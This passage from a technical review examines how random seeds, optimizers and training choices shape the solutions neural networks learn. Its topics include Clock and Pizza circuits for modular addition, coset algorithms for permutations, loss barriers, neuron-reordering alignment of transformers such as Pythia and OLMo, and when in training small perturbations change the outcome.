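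Many networks fit neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and in networks with two to four layers the figure was between 6% and 12%. The other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. The attention setting also varied between runs, so these sweeps don't isolate the effect of the seed.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, come closer to doing so. They trained 703 networks of each architecture with fixed hyperparameters. The standard-attention networks varied widely on both of Zhong and colleagues' measures and overlapped with the constant-attention ones. The seed alone can therefore make a network look more like a Clock or a Pizza.

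They argue that the two were never different algorithms. In both architectures, the input to a typical first-layer neuron, before the ReLU, is close to

cos(wₖa + φ) + cos(wₖb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are phases, which shift the waves sideways. When the phases are equal, this can be rewritten as

(cos wₖa + cos wₖb) cos φ − (sin wₖa + sin wₖb) sin φ

which depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, as in a Pizza. The phases turned out to be nearly equal in both architectures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a Clock and a Pizza. In each, they took a group of neurons that shared a frequency, and the inputs to the group formed the same flat disc. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together were the real exception. Their phases were independent, and the disc became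 a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock does not occur naturally, but their results show a larger difference between the two architectures than this suggests. Some neurons in the standard-attention networks carried a term that depends directly on a + b, which requires the multiplication that defines a Clock. The two architectures also differed clearly in gradient symmetry. The statistical distance between their scores was 0.78, compared with about 0 for identical distributions. It seems more accurate to say that standard attention adds a varying amount of multiplication to a mostly Pizza-like first layer.

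### The dispute over group multiplication

Modular addition is one of a family of tasks called group multiplication. Another is combining permutations, which means finding which of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects has the same effect as doing two given reorderings one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for the entire family. It relies on matrix representations, which assign a matrix ρ(g) to each group element g so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). (These have nothing to do with representations in the sense of activations.) The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and gives each answer c the logit

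trace(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹)

The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2 cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), twice the Clock logit.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main permutation network, two matrix representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing the rest left the loss unchanged. Which representations a network used depended on the seed. Over 50 seeds, the most common were a single number recording whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and one particular set of 4 × 4 matrices. Some networks used a different 4 × 4 set or 5 × 5 matrices, some used more than two representations, and none used the 6 × 6 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern across seven groups and two architectures. They call it weak universality,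 meaning that networks share general principles, whereas strong universality would require them to share specific features and circuits too.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup for permutations of five and six objects and found what they considered a different algorithm. They were led to it by noticing that most neurons received only a handful of distinct input values. Suppose the first permutation moves the object in place 5 to place m, and the second moves whatever is in place n to place 1. Together they move the object from place 5 to place 1 exactly when m = n. One kind of neuron tests whether m = n. The first permutation contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 as m goes from 1 to 5, and the second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 as n does, so the total is zero only if m = n. The neuron's ReLU sets negative totals to zero as well,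 but a second neuron with all the signs reversed detects them.

The permutations that share a value of m form a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. Together, 25 tests, one for each pair of starting place and destination, identify every permutation. Other neurons used other cosets.

The two algorithms can produce the same logits up to a constant. An ideal coset circuit could score each answer by counting how many of the five objects the answer puts in the right place, and this count is always 1 plus the trace for the common 4 × 4 representation. Only the hidden neurons can distinguish the algorithms, and their few distinct input values favor the coset algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues did find the product ρ(ab) in the hidden neurons for the 4 × 4 representation, but it made up only 11% of those neurons' variance.

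This disagreement arose because two teams described the same kind of network differently, not because of the seed or the hyperparameters. Stander and colleagues inferred that confident conclusions are very hard to reach even in a setting this simple.

### One strategy for all of them?

Clocks, Pizzas and coset circuits might still be versions of a single strategy, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For 10 + 3 with p = 12, as before, the inputs leave remainders 1 and 0 on division by 3, so the answer must leave 1. On division by 4 they leave 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so the answer must again leave 1. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and the only number from 0 to 11 in both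 cosets is 1.

This cannot work for a prime such as 59, which has no factors besides 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, whose members a neuron responds to similarly but not identically. For a neuron with frequency 17, adding 7 to a number barely changes its position on the neuron's circle, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 more than twice 59. So 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14 are neighbors on the circle and get similar responses. Neurons with other frequencies group the numbers differently, and only the right answer is near the middle of the favored group at every frequency.

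The number of frequencies this takes grows with the logarithm of p. McCracken and colleagues proved that m randomly chosen frequencies give the right answer a lead of more than δm over every wrong answer, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

The correct answer's logit is m, so δ is the lead as a fraction of m. Five frequencies are enough to give a 10% lead with 90% probability when p = 59, and nine are enough when p is a hundred times larger. The number of frequencies in trained Clocks, Pizzas and ordinary feed-forward networks closely followed a logarithmic curve.

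The one exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learned every available frequency (29 for p = 59). Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

Their evidence that neurons behave as described is strong. In feed-forward networks with up to four layers, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves in a and b and keep 100% accuracy across a wide range of hyperparameters. In transformers, these waves were enough only for the first layer, and later layers also required waves in a + b. When p was 66, which does have smaller factors, networks tended to learn the frequencies that give exact cosets.

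The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is loose. In the theorem, a single remainder always leaves several candidates. For example, four of the numbers from 0 to 11 leave remainder 1 when divided by 3. In a Clock with a prime p, a single frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, and the other frequencies only increase its lead. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that single-frequency solutions exist, though networks rarely learn them because the right answer's lead is so small.

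The description of the shared strategy also omits whether a network multiplies its inputs or averages them. A Clock and a Pizza count as the same algorithm under this description, but only the Pizza is systematically weak on nearly opposite pairs. Predicting which sums a network will get wrong when its activations are noisy therefore requires the more detailed description.

McCracken and colleagues tested only modular addition. For permutations, they rely on Stander and colleagues' coset circuits, since exact cosets are a special case of approximate ones. They conjecture that networks trained on any group will use either exact or approximate cosets, but this remains open for groups between modular addition and permutations.

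Earlier studies found that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies at once, apparently with a different and messier algorithm than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this messiness to the coordinates used in the analysis. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, one can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which equals 1. After relabeling each number by its exponent, the paper finds a few clean frequencies and the same algorithm as for addition. This unification is tighter than the one the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem provides for Clocks and Pizzas, because the relabeling is exact and keeps every step, while the theorem ignores the steps in which Clocks and Pizzas differ.

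### How a frequency wins

The seed still affects which frequencies a network uses. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trace this to the initial weights of each neuron. Their main experiments used a two-layer network with 512 hidden neurons and p = 23, which gives 11 frequencies. Each neuron has a list of input weights and a list of output weights, with one weight per number in each. Both lists start random, and each can be written as a constant plus a sum of waves at the 11 frequencies. After training, almost all of each neuron's weight is at one frequency.

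For a given neuron and frequency, let α and φ be the size and phase of the wave in the input weights, and β and ψ those of the wave in the output weights. In trained neurons the output phase is twice the input phase, so D = 2φ − ψ measures the mismatch. While the weights are small, each frequency evolves independently:

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

Under the first two equations, well-matched waves grow, and they grow faster as they get larger. When the two waves start at the same size, the third equation shrinks the mismatch, also faster as they grow. If two frequencies start equally large, one with a mismatch of 10° and the other with 80°, the first initially grows almost six times as fast, since cos 10° is 0.98 and cos 80° is 0.17, and its lead keeps widening.

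He et al. proved that if all frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate. With ordinary random weights, the starting sizes differ, and a larger starting size also helps a frequency dominate. The proof covers early training from small weights, on the full set of sums, with neurons that square their inputs. The same pattern appeared in experiments with ReLU neurons, with slight leakage into multiples of the main frequency.

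The effect of this random assignment on the network as a whole depends on the network's width. If each of 512 neurons ends up with one of 11 frequencies at random, every frequency will almost certainly appear, and two seeds will differ mainly in which neuron has which frequency. In a layer of 16 neurons, an average of 2.4 frequencies would be missing, and the missing ones would vary from seed to seed.

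Leaving out a few frequencies increases a network's loss very little. He and colleagues built networks of 128 neurons with chosen frequencies and measured an average loss of 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, 0.00000003 with eight, and less still with all 11. There are 165 ways to choose eight frequencies out of 11, so the choice of frequencies alone gives a large family of near-degenerate solutions.

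The theory does not yet explain which few frequencies survive in a transformer with a trainable embedding. It treats neurons as independent, but a shared embedding makes them depend on one another.

### The same algorithm with 154 neurons or 254

Even when the algorithm is fixed, the number of neurons that carry it out is not. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, compared learning rules, meaning the method that computes each neuron's learning signal together with the optimizer that turns this signal into weight changes. They used p = 31 and networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, and counted effective neurons with

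(a₁ + … + a₂₅₆)² / (a₁² + … + a₂₅₆²)

where aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. If half of the neurons have equal outgoing weights and the rest have none, the count is 128.

Ordinary training with the optimizer Adam gave about 154 effective neurons. A modification called credit equalization gave about 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Networks trained either way learned the same wave-based algorithm, as did those trained with every other learning rule that reached high test accuracy. The seed made little difference. Over five seeds of ordinary training, the number of effective neurons ranged from about 151 to 172 when test accuracy reached 95%.

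The circuit becomes concentrated because weight decay continually shrinks each neuron's weights, and a neuron stays in use only if its gradient is large enough relative to the decay. In ordinary training, some neurons get much smaller gradients than others and fall out of use. Credit equalization, which rescales each neuron's gradient to the average size for its layer without changing its direction, made the circuit less concentrated. Adjusting only the strength of weight decay for each neuron had the same effect. When eight or more neurons shared one scaling factor, however, the circuit stayed as concentrated as before, because the differences within each group remained.

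These differences affect how well each network tolerates losing neurons. Sager and colleagues could remove 62% of the neurons from the concentrated network, starting with those with the smallest outgoing weights, before test accuracy fell below 90%, but only 20% from the distributed network. The distributed network was more robust when they deleted neurons at random. The size of a circuit found by pruning therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on the task.

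The concentrated network also learned subtraction faster, in 640 passes through the data, compared with 1,540 for the distributed network and 1,410 for a new one. Its nearly unused neurons accounted for about two thirds of its advantage over the distributed network. Earlier training on addition slowed both networks in learning multiplication. They needed at least 1,800 passes, while a new network needed 1,200. Multiplication can use the same algorithm as addition once the numbers are relabeled, but a network trained on addition has arranged the numbers around its circles in the wrong order.

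## Are separately trained solutions joined by paths of low loss?

Reverse-engineering a network's algorithm has worked best on small networks and tasks like modular addition. Researchers can compare much larger networks with a coarser test that measures only the loss along a straight line between two networks' weights.

A fraction t of the way from solution θ_A to solution θ_B, the weights are (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, so each weight is a weighted average of its values in the two networks. The loss barrier is the highest loss on this line minus the average loss of the two ends:

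B = max L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

where the maximum is over all t from 0 to 1. (Some papers weight the two end losses by 1 − t and t instead, which makes no difference at the halfway point.)

Li and Shen measured the loss between two published versions of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. On text from Wikipedia, the two versions had perplexities of 71.19 and 64.09, and the network halfway between them had a perplexity of 36,100. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the three losses are 4.27, 4.16 and 10.49. The halfway loss was the highest they sampled, so the barrier is

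10.49 − ½(4.27 + 4.16) = 6.28

Averaging the weights of two working language models produced a model with a perplexity barely below 50,000, which is what uniform guessing from a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word pieces would give.

### Curved and straight paths

Two solutions with a barrier on the straight line between them may still be joined by a curved path of low loss. In the earlier example with one weight per layer and a loss of ½(ab − 1)², the points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss. Halfway between them, at (1.25, 1.25), the product ab is 1.56 and the loss is 0.16. But the curve ab = 1 also joins them, and the loss is zero all along it.

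In 2018, two groups found low-loss curves between trained solutions of much larger networks (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*; Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*). This is called mode connectivity, where "mode" means a solution. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) summarizes their finding as a path of nearly constant loss between any two local minima. One way to find such a path is to fix its two ends, add a third set of weights that bends the path, and train only that set to keep the loss low along the whole path.

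Spare neurons help to explain why such detours exist. Suppose a network has to output 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1. Two ReLU units can do this, with incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1. Swapping the units gives incoming weights of −1 and 1. Halfway along the straight line between these two versions, both incoming weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input. With only two units, no detour helps. Each incoming weight has to pass through 0 to change sign, and at that moment at least one of the two inputs activates neither unit. A third unit with an outgoing weight of 0 makes a detour possible:

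1. Set the third unit's incoming weight to 1. It has no outgoing weight yet, so the output doesn't change.
2. Gradually transfer the first unit's outgoing weight to the third unit, which responds to the same input.
3. The first unit is now spare, so change its incoming weight from 1 to −1.
4. Transfer the second unit's outgoing weight to the first, change the second unit's incoming weight to 1, and transfer the third unit's outgoing weight to the second.

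The first two units have now swapped roles, and the network gave the right answers throughout.

Straight paths of low loss are much rarer. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of one network with different data orders and image augmentation, then measured the barrier along the straight path between them. They call two solutions linearly mode connected if this barrier is about zero. Copies that share an early phase of training can be connected in this way. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, list only one other known method for obtaining linearly connected solutions, which is reordering the neurons of separately trained networks.

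### Reordering the neurons

Reordering the units would remove the barrier in the swapped-units example, since the two networks would then be identical. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that something similar holds for ordinary training. In the version given in *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), most solutions that gradient descent finds can have their units reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of these solutions. They would then all lie in one basin, a region of low loss where the straight line between any two points crosses no barrier.

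*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) defines a weaker property, in which every pair of networks has some reordering of neurons that removes the loss barrier between them. Most experiments test only pairs. The reordering may differ from pair to pair, so if network A needs one order to line up with B and another to line up with C, the three networks might not fit into one basin even though each pair can be joined without a barrier.

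Reordering hidden units provably connects all solutions in one simple family of networks, though not by straight lines. In the earlier two-layer network with no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix Q gave another solution. Suppose the hidden layer has the same width as the input and output, and the target requires invertible weights. The solutions then form two separate pieces, one where Q's determinant is positive and one where it is negative, because any continuous path between them would pass through a determinant of 0, where Q has no inverse. Swapping two hidden units flips the sign of the determinant, so it moves a solution from one piece to the other. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves the result for any number of layers.

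For trained nonlinear networks, the difficulty is finding a good order. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 10^55,109 possible orders, so Ainsworth and colleagues compared three methods that avoid trying them all:

- Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs units with similar activations. Each layer is a separate problem with a fast exact solution.
- Weight matching pairs units with similar incoming and outgoing weights, and needs no data. Reordering one layer changes the best order for its neighbors, and the combined problem is NP-hard, so the method improves one layer at a time until nothing changes. This usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.
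- The third method trains the reordering directly to lower the loss of the halfway network. It gave the lowest barriers, but was by far the most expensive.

Ainsworth and colleagues were the first to achieve a barrier of zero between two separately trained ResNets, on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, reordering only lowered the barrier, though they suspected it would work better on wider networks. They also constructed by hand a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect, so low barriers depend partly on which solutions training tends to find, not only on the architecture.

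Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, tested the conjecture at different widths using activation matching. In wide fully connected networks, reordering the neurons removed the barrier. In narrower ones, a barrier remained, though they note that a better order might exist and that checking every order is infeasible. A clear barrier also remained in most of their convolutional networks, including wide ones. It was higher when the learning rate was large enough to make training nearly unstable. They take this as a sign that large learning rates lead to more varied solutions, so a hyperparameter can affect how much difference the seed makes.

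### Aligning transformers

Reordering units covers only some of a transformer's symmetries, which also include rotations of the residual stream. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) extended weight matching to include these rotations. The method first finds the rotation that best aligns the two models' matrices for reading from and writing to the residual stream. It then pairs attention heads by comparing the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, which do not depend on how a head arranges its internal coordinates. Finally, it pairs the feed-forward units. Each step affects the others, so the method repeats all three.

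Weight matching makes the weights similar, but similar weights don't guarantee a low loss in between. Theus and colleagues therefore added learned matching:

1. Start with the rotation and pairings from weight matching, and apply them to network B.
2. Pick a random point near the middle of the line from A to the transformed B.
3. Measure the loss of the network at that point on a batch of training data.
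4. Adjust the rotation and pairings by gradient descent to lower this loss, and repeat from step 2.

The transformed B still computes the same function as the original, so any improvement is in the networks on the path between the two endpoints. For small image transformers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seeds, the loss barrier was 1.69 without alignment, 0.36 after weight matching and 0.00 after learned matching. For two small language models in the style of GPT-2, the barriers were 4.35, 1.57 and 0.41. Almost all the gain from learned matching came from small corrections to the rotation, while the pairings of heads and feed-forward units hardly changed.

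Li and Shen's dual learned matching transforms both networks toward each other. It also adjusts the coordinates inside each attention head and trains on points along the entire line between them, instead of only near the middle. For Pythia-160M, weight matching lowered the loss barrier only from 6.28 to 6.04. Theus and colleagues' learned matching lowered it to 0.39, and dual matching lowered it to 0.18. A barrier of 0.18 corresponds to about a 20% increase in perplexity.

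These barriers do not isolate the effect of the seed, because the networks in each Pythia pair trained on different data. One used the Pile, a large collection of text, and the other used a version of the Pile with duplicates removed. Li and Shen do not say whether the seeds differed as well. Their results for all the language models were:

| Pair of models | Difference in training | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after dual matching |
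|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | Duplicates removed for one | 9.89 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-70M | Duplicates removed for one | 5.90 | 0.06 |
| Pythia-160M | Duplicates removed for one | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | Duplicates removed for one | 4.99 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | Duplicates removed for one | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Duplicates removed for one | 5.91 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Duplicates removed for one | 3.74 | 0.18 |
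| Hugging Face 1.8B | Educational web pages or the Pile | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | Not stated | 8.10 | 1.53 |

The barrier for OLMo-7B is more than eight times that for Pythia-6.9B, although the models are about the same size. The training text may matter, but it cannot fully explain the gap, because the Hugging Face models trained on very different text and had a much lower barrier than OLMo. Li and Shen also mention initialization and optimization as possible causes. The search itself could be another, because they ran it for 50,000 steps on most Pythia models but only 20,000 on the two largest pairs, and used lower learning rates for OLMo than for any Pythia model.

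### Solutions from different optimizers

The choice of optimizer can also affect which solutions training reaches. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, with the newer Muon. Earlier theory shows that if training with weight decay λ converges, AdamW ends at a solution where no single weight exceeds 1/λ in absolute value. With Muon, the limit of 1/λ applies instead to each matrix's largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

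Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network, any two zero-loss solutions within one optimizer's limit are joined by a path of zero-loss solutions that stays within that limit. The proof uses spare neurons, as in the three-unit example. Neurons that respond to the same training inputs and have outgoing weights of the same sign can merge, which leaves enough unused neurons to build the second solution alongside the first. The sets of zero-loss solutions within two different optimizers' limits may overlap or be separate, depending on the data and the amount of weight decay.

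In a very narrow network, two optimizers can reach solutions that no low-loss path connects. Zhang and colleagues constructed a dataset of pairs of opposite inputs, x and −x, for a network with two neurons. In any perfect solution, each neuron responds to exactly one input from each pair. To change which neuron responds to which input, the network must pass through a point where one input activates neither neuron, as in the two-unit example. They chose the data so that AdamW and Muon tend to reach different assignments, and every path between the two assignments reaches a loss of at least ½.

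Separately trained small GPT-2 models were joined by paths of low loss once the paths were allowed to bend. Across five datasets, after learned matching had aligned the models, average barriers along a straight path were 0.26 to 0.45 between two AdamW models and 0.18 to 0.43 between two Muon models. Adding a single trainable bend to the path reduced all of these to 0.06 or less. The models and datasets were the same, so most of the barrier that remained after alignment came from requiring a straight path.

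A bent path also joined an AdamW model to a Muon model, with a loss between 3.48 and 3.55 at every reported point. The loss hardly changed along this path, even though one layer's stable rank rose steadily from 60.6 to 139.9. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and is roughly the number of directions that the matrix stretches strongly.

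### Giving each neuron a fixed role

Nobody would need to search for an alignment if every neuron learned the same feature in every run. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, call this neuron identifiability and studied how to produce it. They replace a layer's weights W with

F + D ⊙ W

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Training changes only W, while F and D are random matrices that stay the same in every run. Setting some entries of D to 0, for example, prevents a neuron from using some of its inputs. The neurons are then no longer interchangeable in principle, because each has different fixed weights.

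This often makes little difference in practice, because inputs tend to be correlated. Suppose a layer has four inputs that carry two signals. Input 1 carries the first signal, and input 2 carries a copy of it at a tenth of the strength. Inputs 3 and 4 carry the second signal in the same way. A neuron connected only to inputs 1 and 4 can recover the first signal with a weight of 1, but needs a weight of 10 to recover the second. For a neuron connected only to inputs 2 and 3, these weights are reversed. Either neuron can recover either signal, but weight decay strongly favors the assignment with the smaller weights. If the copies were at full strength, both assignments would need weights of the same size, and the initial weights would again determine which neuron recovers which signal.

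Bürgin and colleagues derived the cost of a swap for the case where the fixed weights are much larger than the trained ones. Exchanging the roles of neurons i and j then increases the sum of squared weights by about

(2/μ) ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

where vᵢ is the part of neuron i's fixed weights that lies in the directions in which the data vary, and μ is the average squared entry of D. If the data vary in only a few directions, a wide layer will have some neurons with nearly equal v, and those can swap roles at little cost. In an experiment with 64 neurons, averaging two networks without any alignment lowered accuracy by 46.4 percentage points when the data varied in 2 dimensions, 15.7 points with 8 dimensions and 6.1 points with 32.

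Large fixed weights gave low barriers without alignment in fully connected networks on handwritten digits, and to some extent in ResNets on CIFAR-10. When the fixed weights were zero, the barriers without alignment were high, even though the networks had formally lost the symmetry. However, large fixed weights keep a network close to its random starting features, which limits what it can learn. Agreement between such networks is weak evidence about whether ordinary networks would agree.

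### From a flat path to the same solution

Li and Shen take the low barriers as a sign that networks converge to functionally similar solutions, but a low barrier alone does not establish this. In the two-weight network from the start, the solutions (1, 1) and (7, −5) lie on a straight line of zero loss, so the barrier between them is exactly zero without any alignment. Yet on the new input (1, 0), the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 7.

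The choice of alignment can also contribute to the performance of the averaged network. Benzing and colleagues trained two fully connected networks, found the reordering that lined them up, and applied it to the networks' random initial weights from before training. The average of the two untrained networks then classified images significantly better than chance. Neither had learned anything, so the improvement must have come from the reordering. (This did not work for convolutional networks.)

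Learned matching can do this even more easily, because it trains directly on the loss of the interpolated networks. Li and Shen trained their alignments on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barriers on held-out text from the same collection. For Pythia-160M, perplexity fell from 71 at one end to 45 a tenth of the way along the line, rose to 82, fell to 48, and rose again to 65 at the other end. Averaging had made the networks near the ends better at predicting Wikipedia text than either original. The barrier formula compares the peak only with the ends, so it gives 0.18, although the loss rises by 0.60 from its lowest point to the peak.

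Merging can hurt performance on other tasks in ways that the barrier on Wikipedia text does not measure. The barrier for Pythia-410M was 0.37, but accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 81.5% for the original model to 60.0% for the merged one. On two-choice questions about everyday physics, it fell from 66.4% to 55.7%, barely above the 55.4% from averaging without alignment. Theus and colleagues also cite evidence that reorderings learned from the loss carry over less well to a third network than those from weight matching, perhaps because the learned reorderings overfit to one pair of networks.

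A high barrier is also hard to interpret, because a search cannot rule out a lower one. After weight matching, the measured barrier between the two Pythia-160M networks was 6.04, but a better search reduced it to 0.18. Transforming both networks instead of one lowered the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18 in an otherwise identical procedure, even though Li and Shen proved that it makes no additional alignments possible. The result also depends on where the search starts. When Theus and colleagues started learned matching from the weight-matching solution, the barrier between image transformers disappeared within two passes through the data. Without this start, a barrier remained after 15 passes.

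Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, nevertheless argue that if no straight low-loss path exists even after accounting for symmetries, the two networks must use different mechanisms. They say two networks share a mechanism if the same kinds of changes to the input leave both losses unaffected, even if their circuits differ. In their main test, they trained one ResNet on images containing a small box whose position revealed the label, and another on ordinary images. Moving the boxes at random greatly reduced the first network's accuracy but did not affect the second's. A curved path of low loss still joined the two, so networks with different mechanisms can be connected by a curve without a barrier. The straight path had a barrier, which activation matching did not remove. Lubana and colleagues could attribute this barrier to different mechanisms with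 some confidence because they had built the difference into the training data. Nobody has such independent evidence for the two OLMo models, so their barrier of 1.53 could reflect either different mechanisms or an alignment that the search did not find.

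## When in training is the solution chosen?

Frankle and colleagues found that copies of a network can end up with no loss barrier between them if they share an early phase of training, so a run seems to settle into one basin long before it finishes. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats their experiment with a 110-layer image classifier and reports that the shared phase can be a small part of training. Sharing only the later phase did not remove the barrier in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), where copies were taken from two separate runs at the same point and then trained on the same data in the same order. The copies' weight matrices also stretched inputs most strongly in different directions.

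### Changing one copy slightly

Frankle and colleagues' copies saw different data orders after the split, so noise kept pushing them apart. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed that noise to find out when a single small change is enough to separate two copies:

1. Start from some set of weights, either random or from earlier training.
2. Train the network for t steps.
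3. Make two copies and add a small random change to the weights of one.
4. Train both copies to the end with the same data order, the same image augmentation and deterministic arithmetic.
5. Compare the two solutions.

Kwok and colleagues mainly used a 20-layer ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At the very start of training, a change of 0.01% of the size of the initial weights produced a large barrier, and so did a change to a single weight. Summers and Dinneen had already shown that changing one weight can alter a network's predictions. Kwok and colleagues added measurements of how the effect depends on when the change is made. Changes of the same size led to much smaller barriers when made 0.5% of the way through training, about 125 steps in, before the learning rate had reached its peak. After the halfway point, only changes as large as 10% of the size of the initial weights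 produced a barrier.

The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, where small differences grow exponentially. The comparison is loose because neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially during training.

### Different functions or reordered neurons?

Weight matching, which reorders the neurons of one copy to match the other, did not reduce the barriers. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies probably compute different functions. They argue that weight matching usually removes at least part of the barrier between networks with different initial weights, so it should have helped with copies that began identically. They acknowledge that a better alignment method that uses more compute might have succeeded.

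Li and Shen's Pythia-160M models give that caveat some support, because weight matching also did little to align them, but a better method succeeded. Those models are transformers, though, which have more symmetries than ResNets.

Two other measurements support the conclusion without relying on any alignment. A version of CKA, which ignores the order of neurons, showed that the copies' representations differed more when the change came earlier or was larger. A classifier that averaged the two copies' outputs was more accurate when their representations differed more. If the copies had computed the same function with their neurons in a different order, averaging their outputs would not have improved accuracy.

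So the networks differed at least partly in function. They may still have used the same algorithm, because two networks can follow the same procedure and make mistakes on different images. Even pairs with no barrier had somewhat different representations.

### What makes training more or less stable

In the same ResNet experiments, copies stayed closer together when the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, was ten times as long, or when batches were four times as large. Training was most stable in a network with fewer, wider layers and about the same total number of weights, so the benefit may not come from width alone. Adam and weight decay both made training less stable. Combining the wider network with the longer warm-up improved stability more than either did alone, but a change at the very start of training still produced a barrier.

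Training was far more stable when it started from a network already pretrained on a large general dataset. This second stage, usually shorter and on a narrower task, is called fine-tuning. More pretraining generally increased stability for image classifiers but sometimes reduced it for language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT language model from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two tasks about how a pair of texts relate, the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers. On one of these tasks it also reached the highest accuracy, 91% compared with 89% and 84%, so lower stability did not mean worse performance. Longer pretraining also sometimes reduced stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on math problems. They speculate that the models had overfitted to their pretraining text.

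### A later sensitive period in language models

Pretraining a language model can have a sensitive period much later than the first 0.5%. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. They then made tiny changes to saved checkpoints and continued training both versions on the same batches. These were the results 1,000 steps later:

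| | Change at step 2,000 | Change at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement on the likeliest next token | About 27% | 1% to 1.5% |
| Identical generated texts | 0% | 75% |
| Identical benchmark answers | 87% | 99% |

The average loss on held-out text differed by at most 0.06. Loss barely changes when two nearly tied tokens swap ranks, but the swap can change everything the model writes afterward. Accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change. In one comparison, a change at step 2,000 altered 28 of 200 answers on a test of everyday physics, but accuracy stayed at 56.0%.

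The most sensitive checkpoint also depended on the seed. In three runs it came at steps 2,000, 1,500 and 3,500, or between 30% and 70% of the way through training. This does not necessarily conflict with the ResNet results, because two models can disagree on near-tied predictions without a loss barrier between them. A language model may settle into a basin early while many of its predictions can still change.

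How training continues depends on the optimizer's state as well as the weights. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and small changes to either average separated the two versions about as much as changes to the weights did. A checkpoint without these averages is therefore not enough to reproduce the rest of a run.

Differences between seeds can also shrink again. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-token probabilities differed between seeds throughout training. At first, the models' predictions were nearly uniform. The models then became sharply more alike, then sharply less alike, and then slowly more alike again. Larger models went through the last phase faster, and the smallest never reached it. Predictions of common words and grammatical words such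 as "the" converged faster and more reliably than those of rare words and content words.

### How long the initial weights matter
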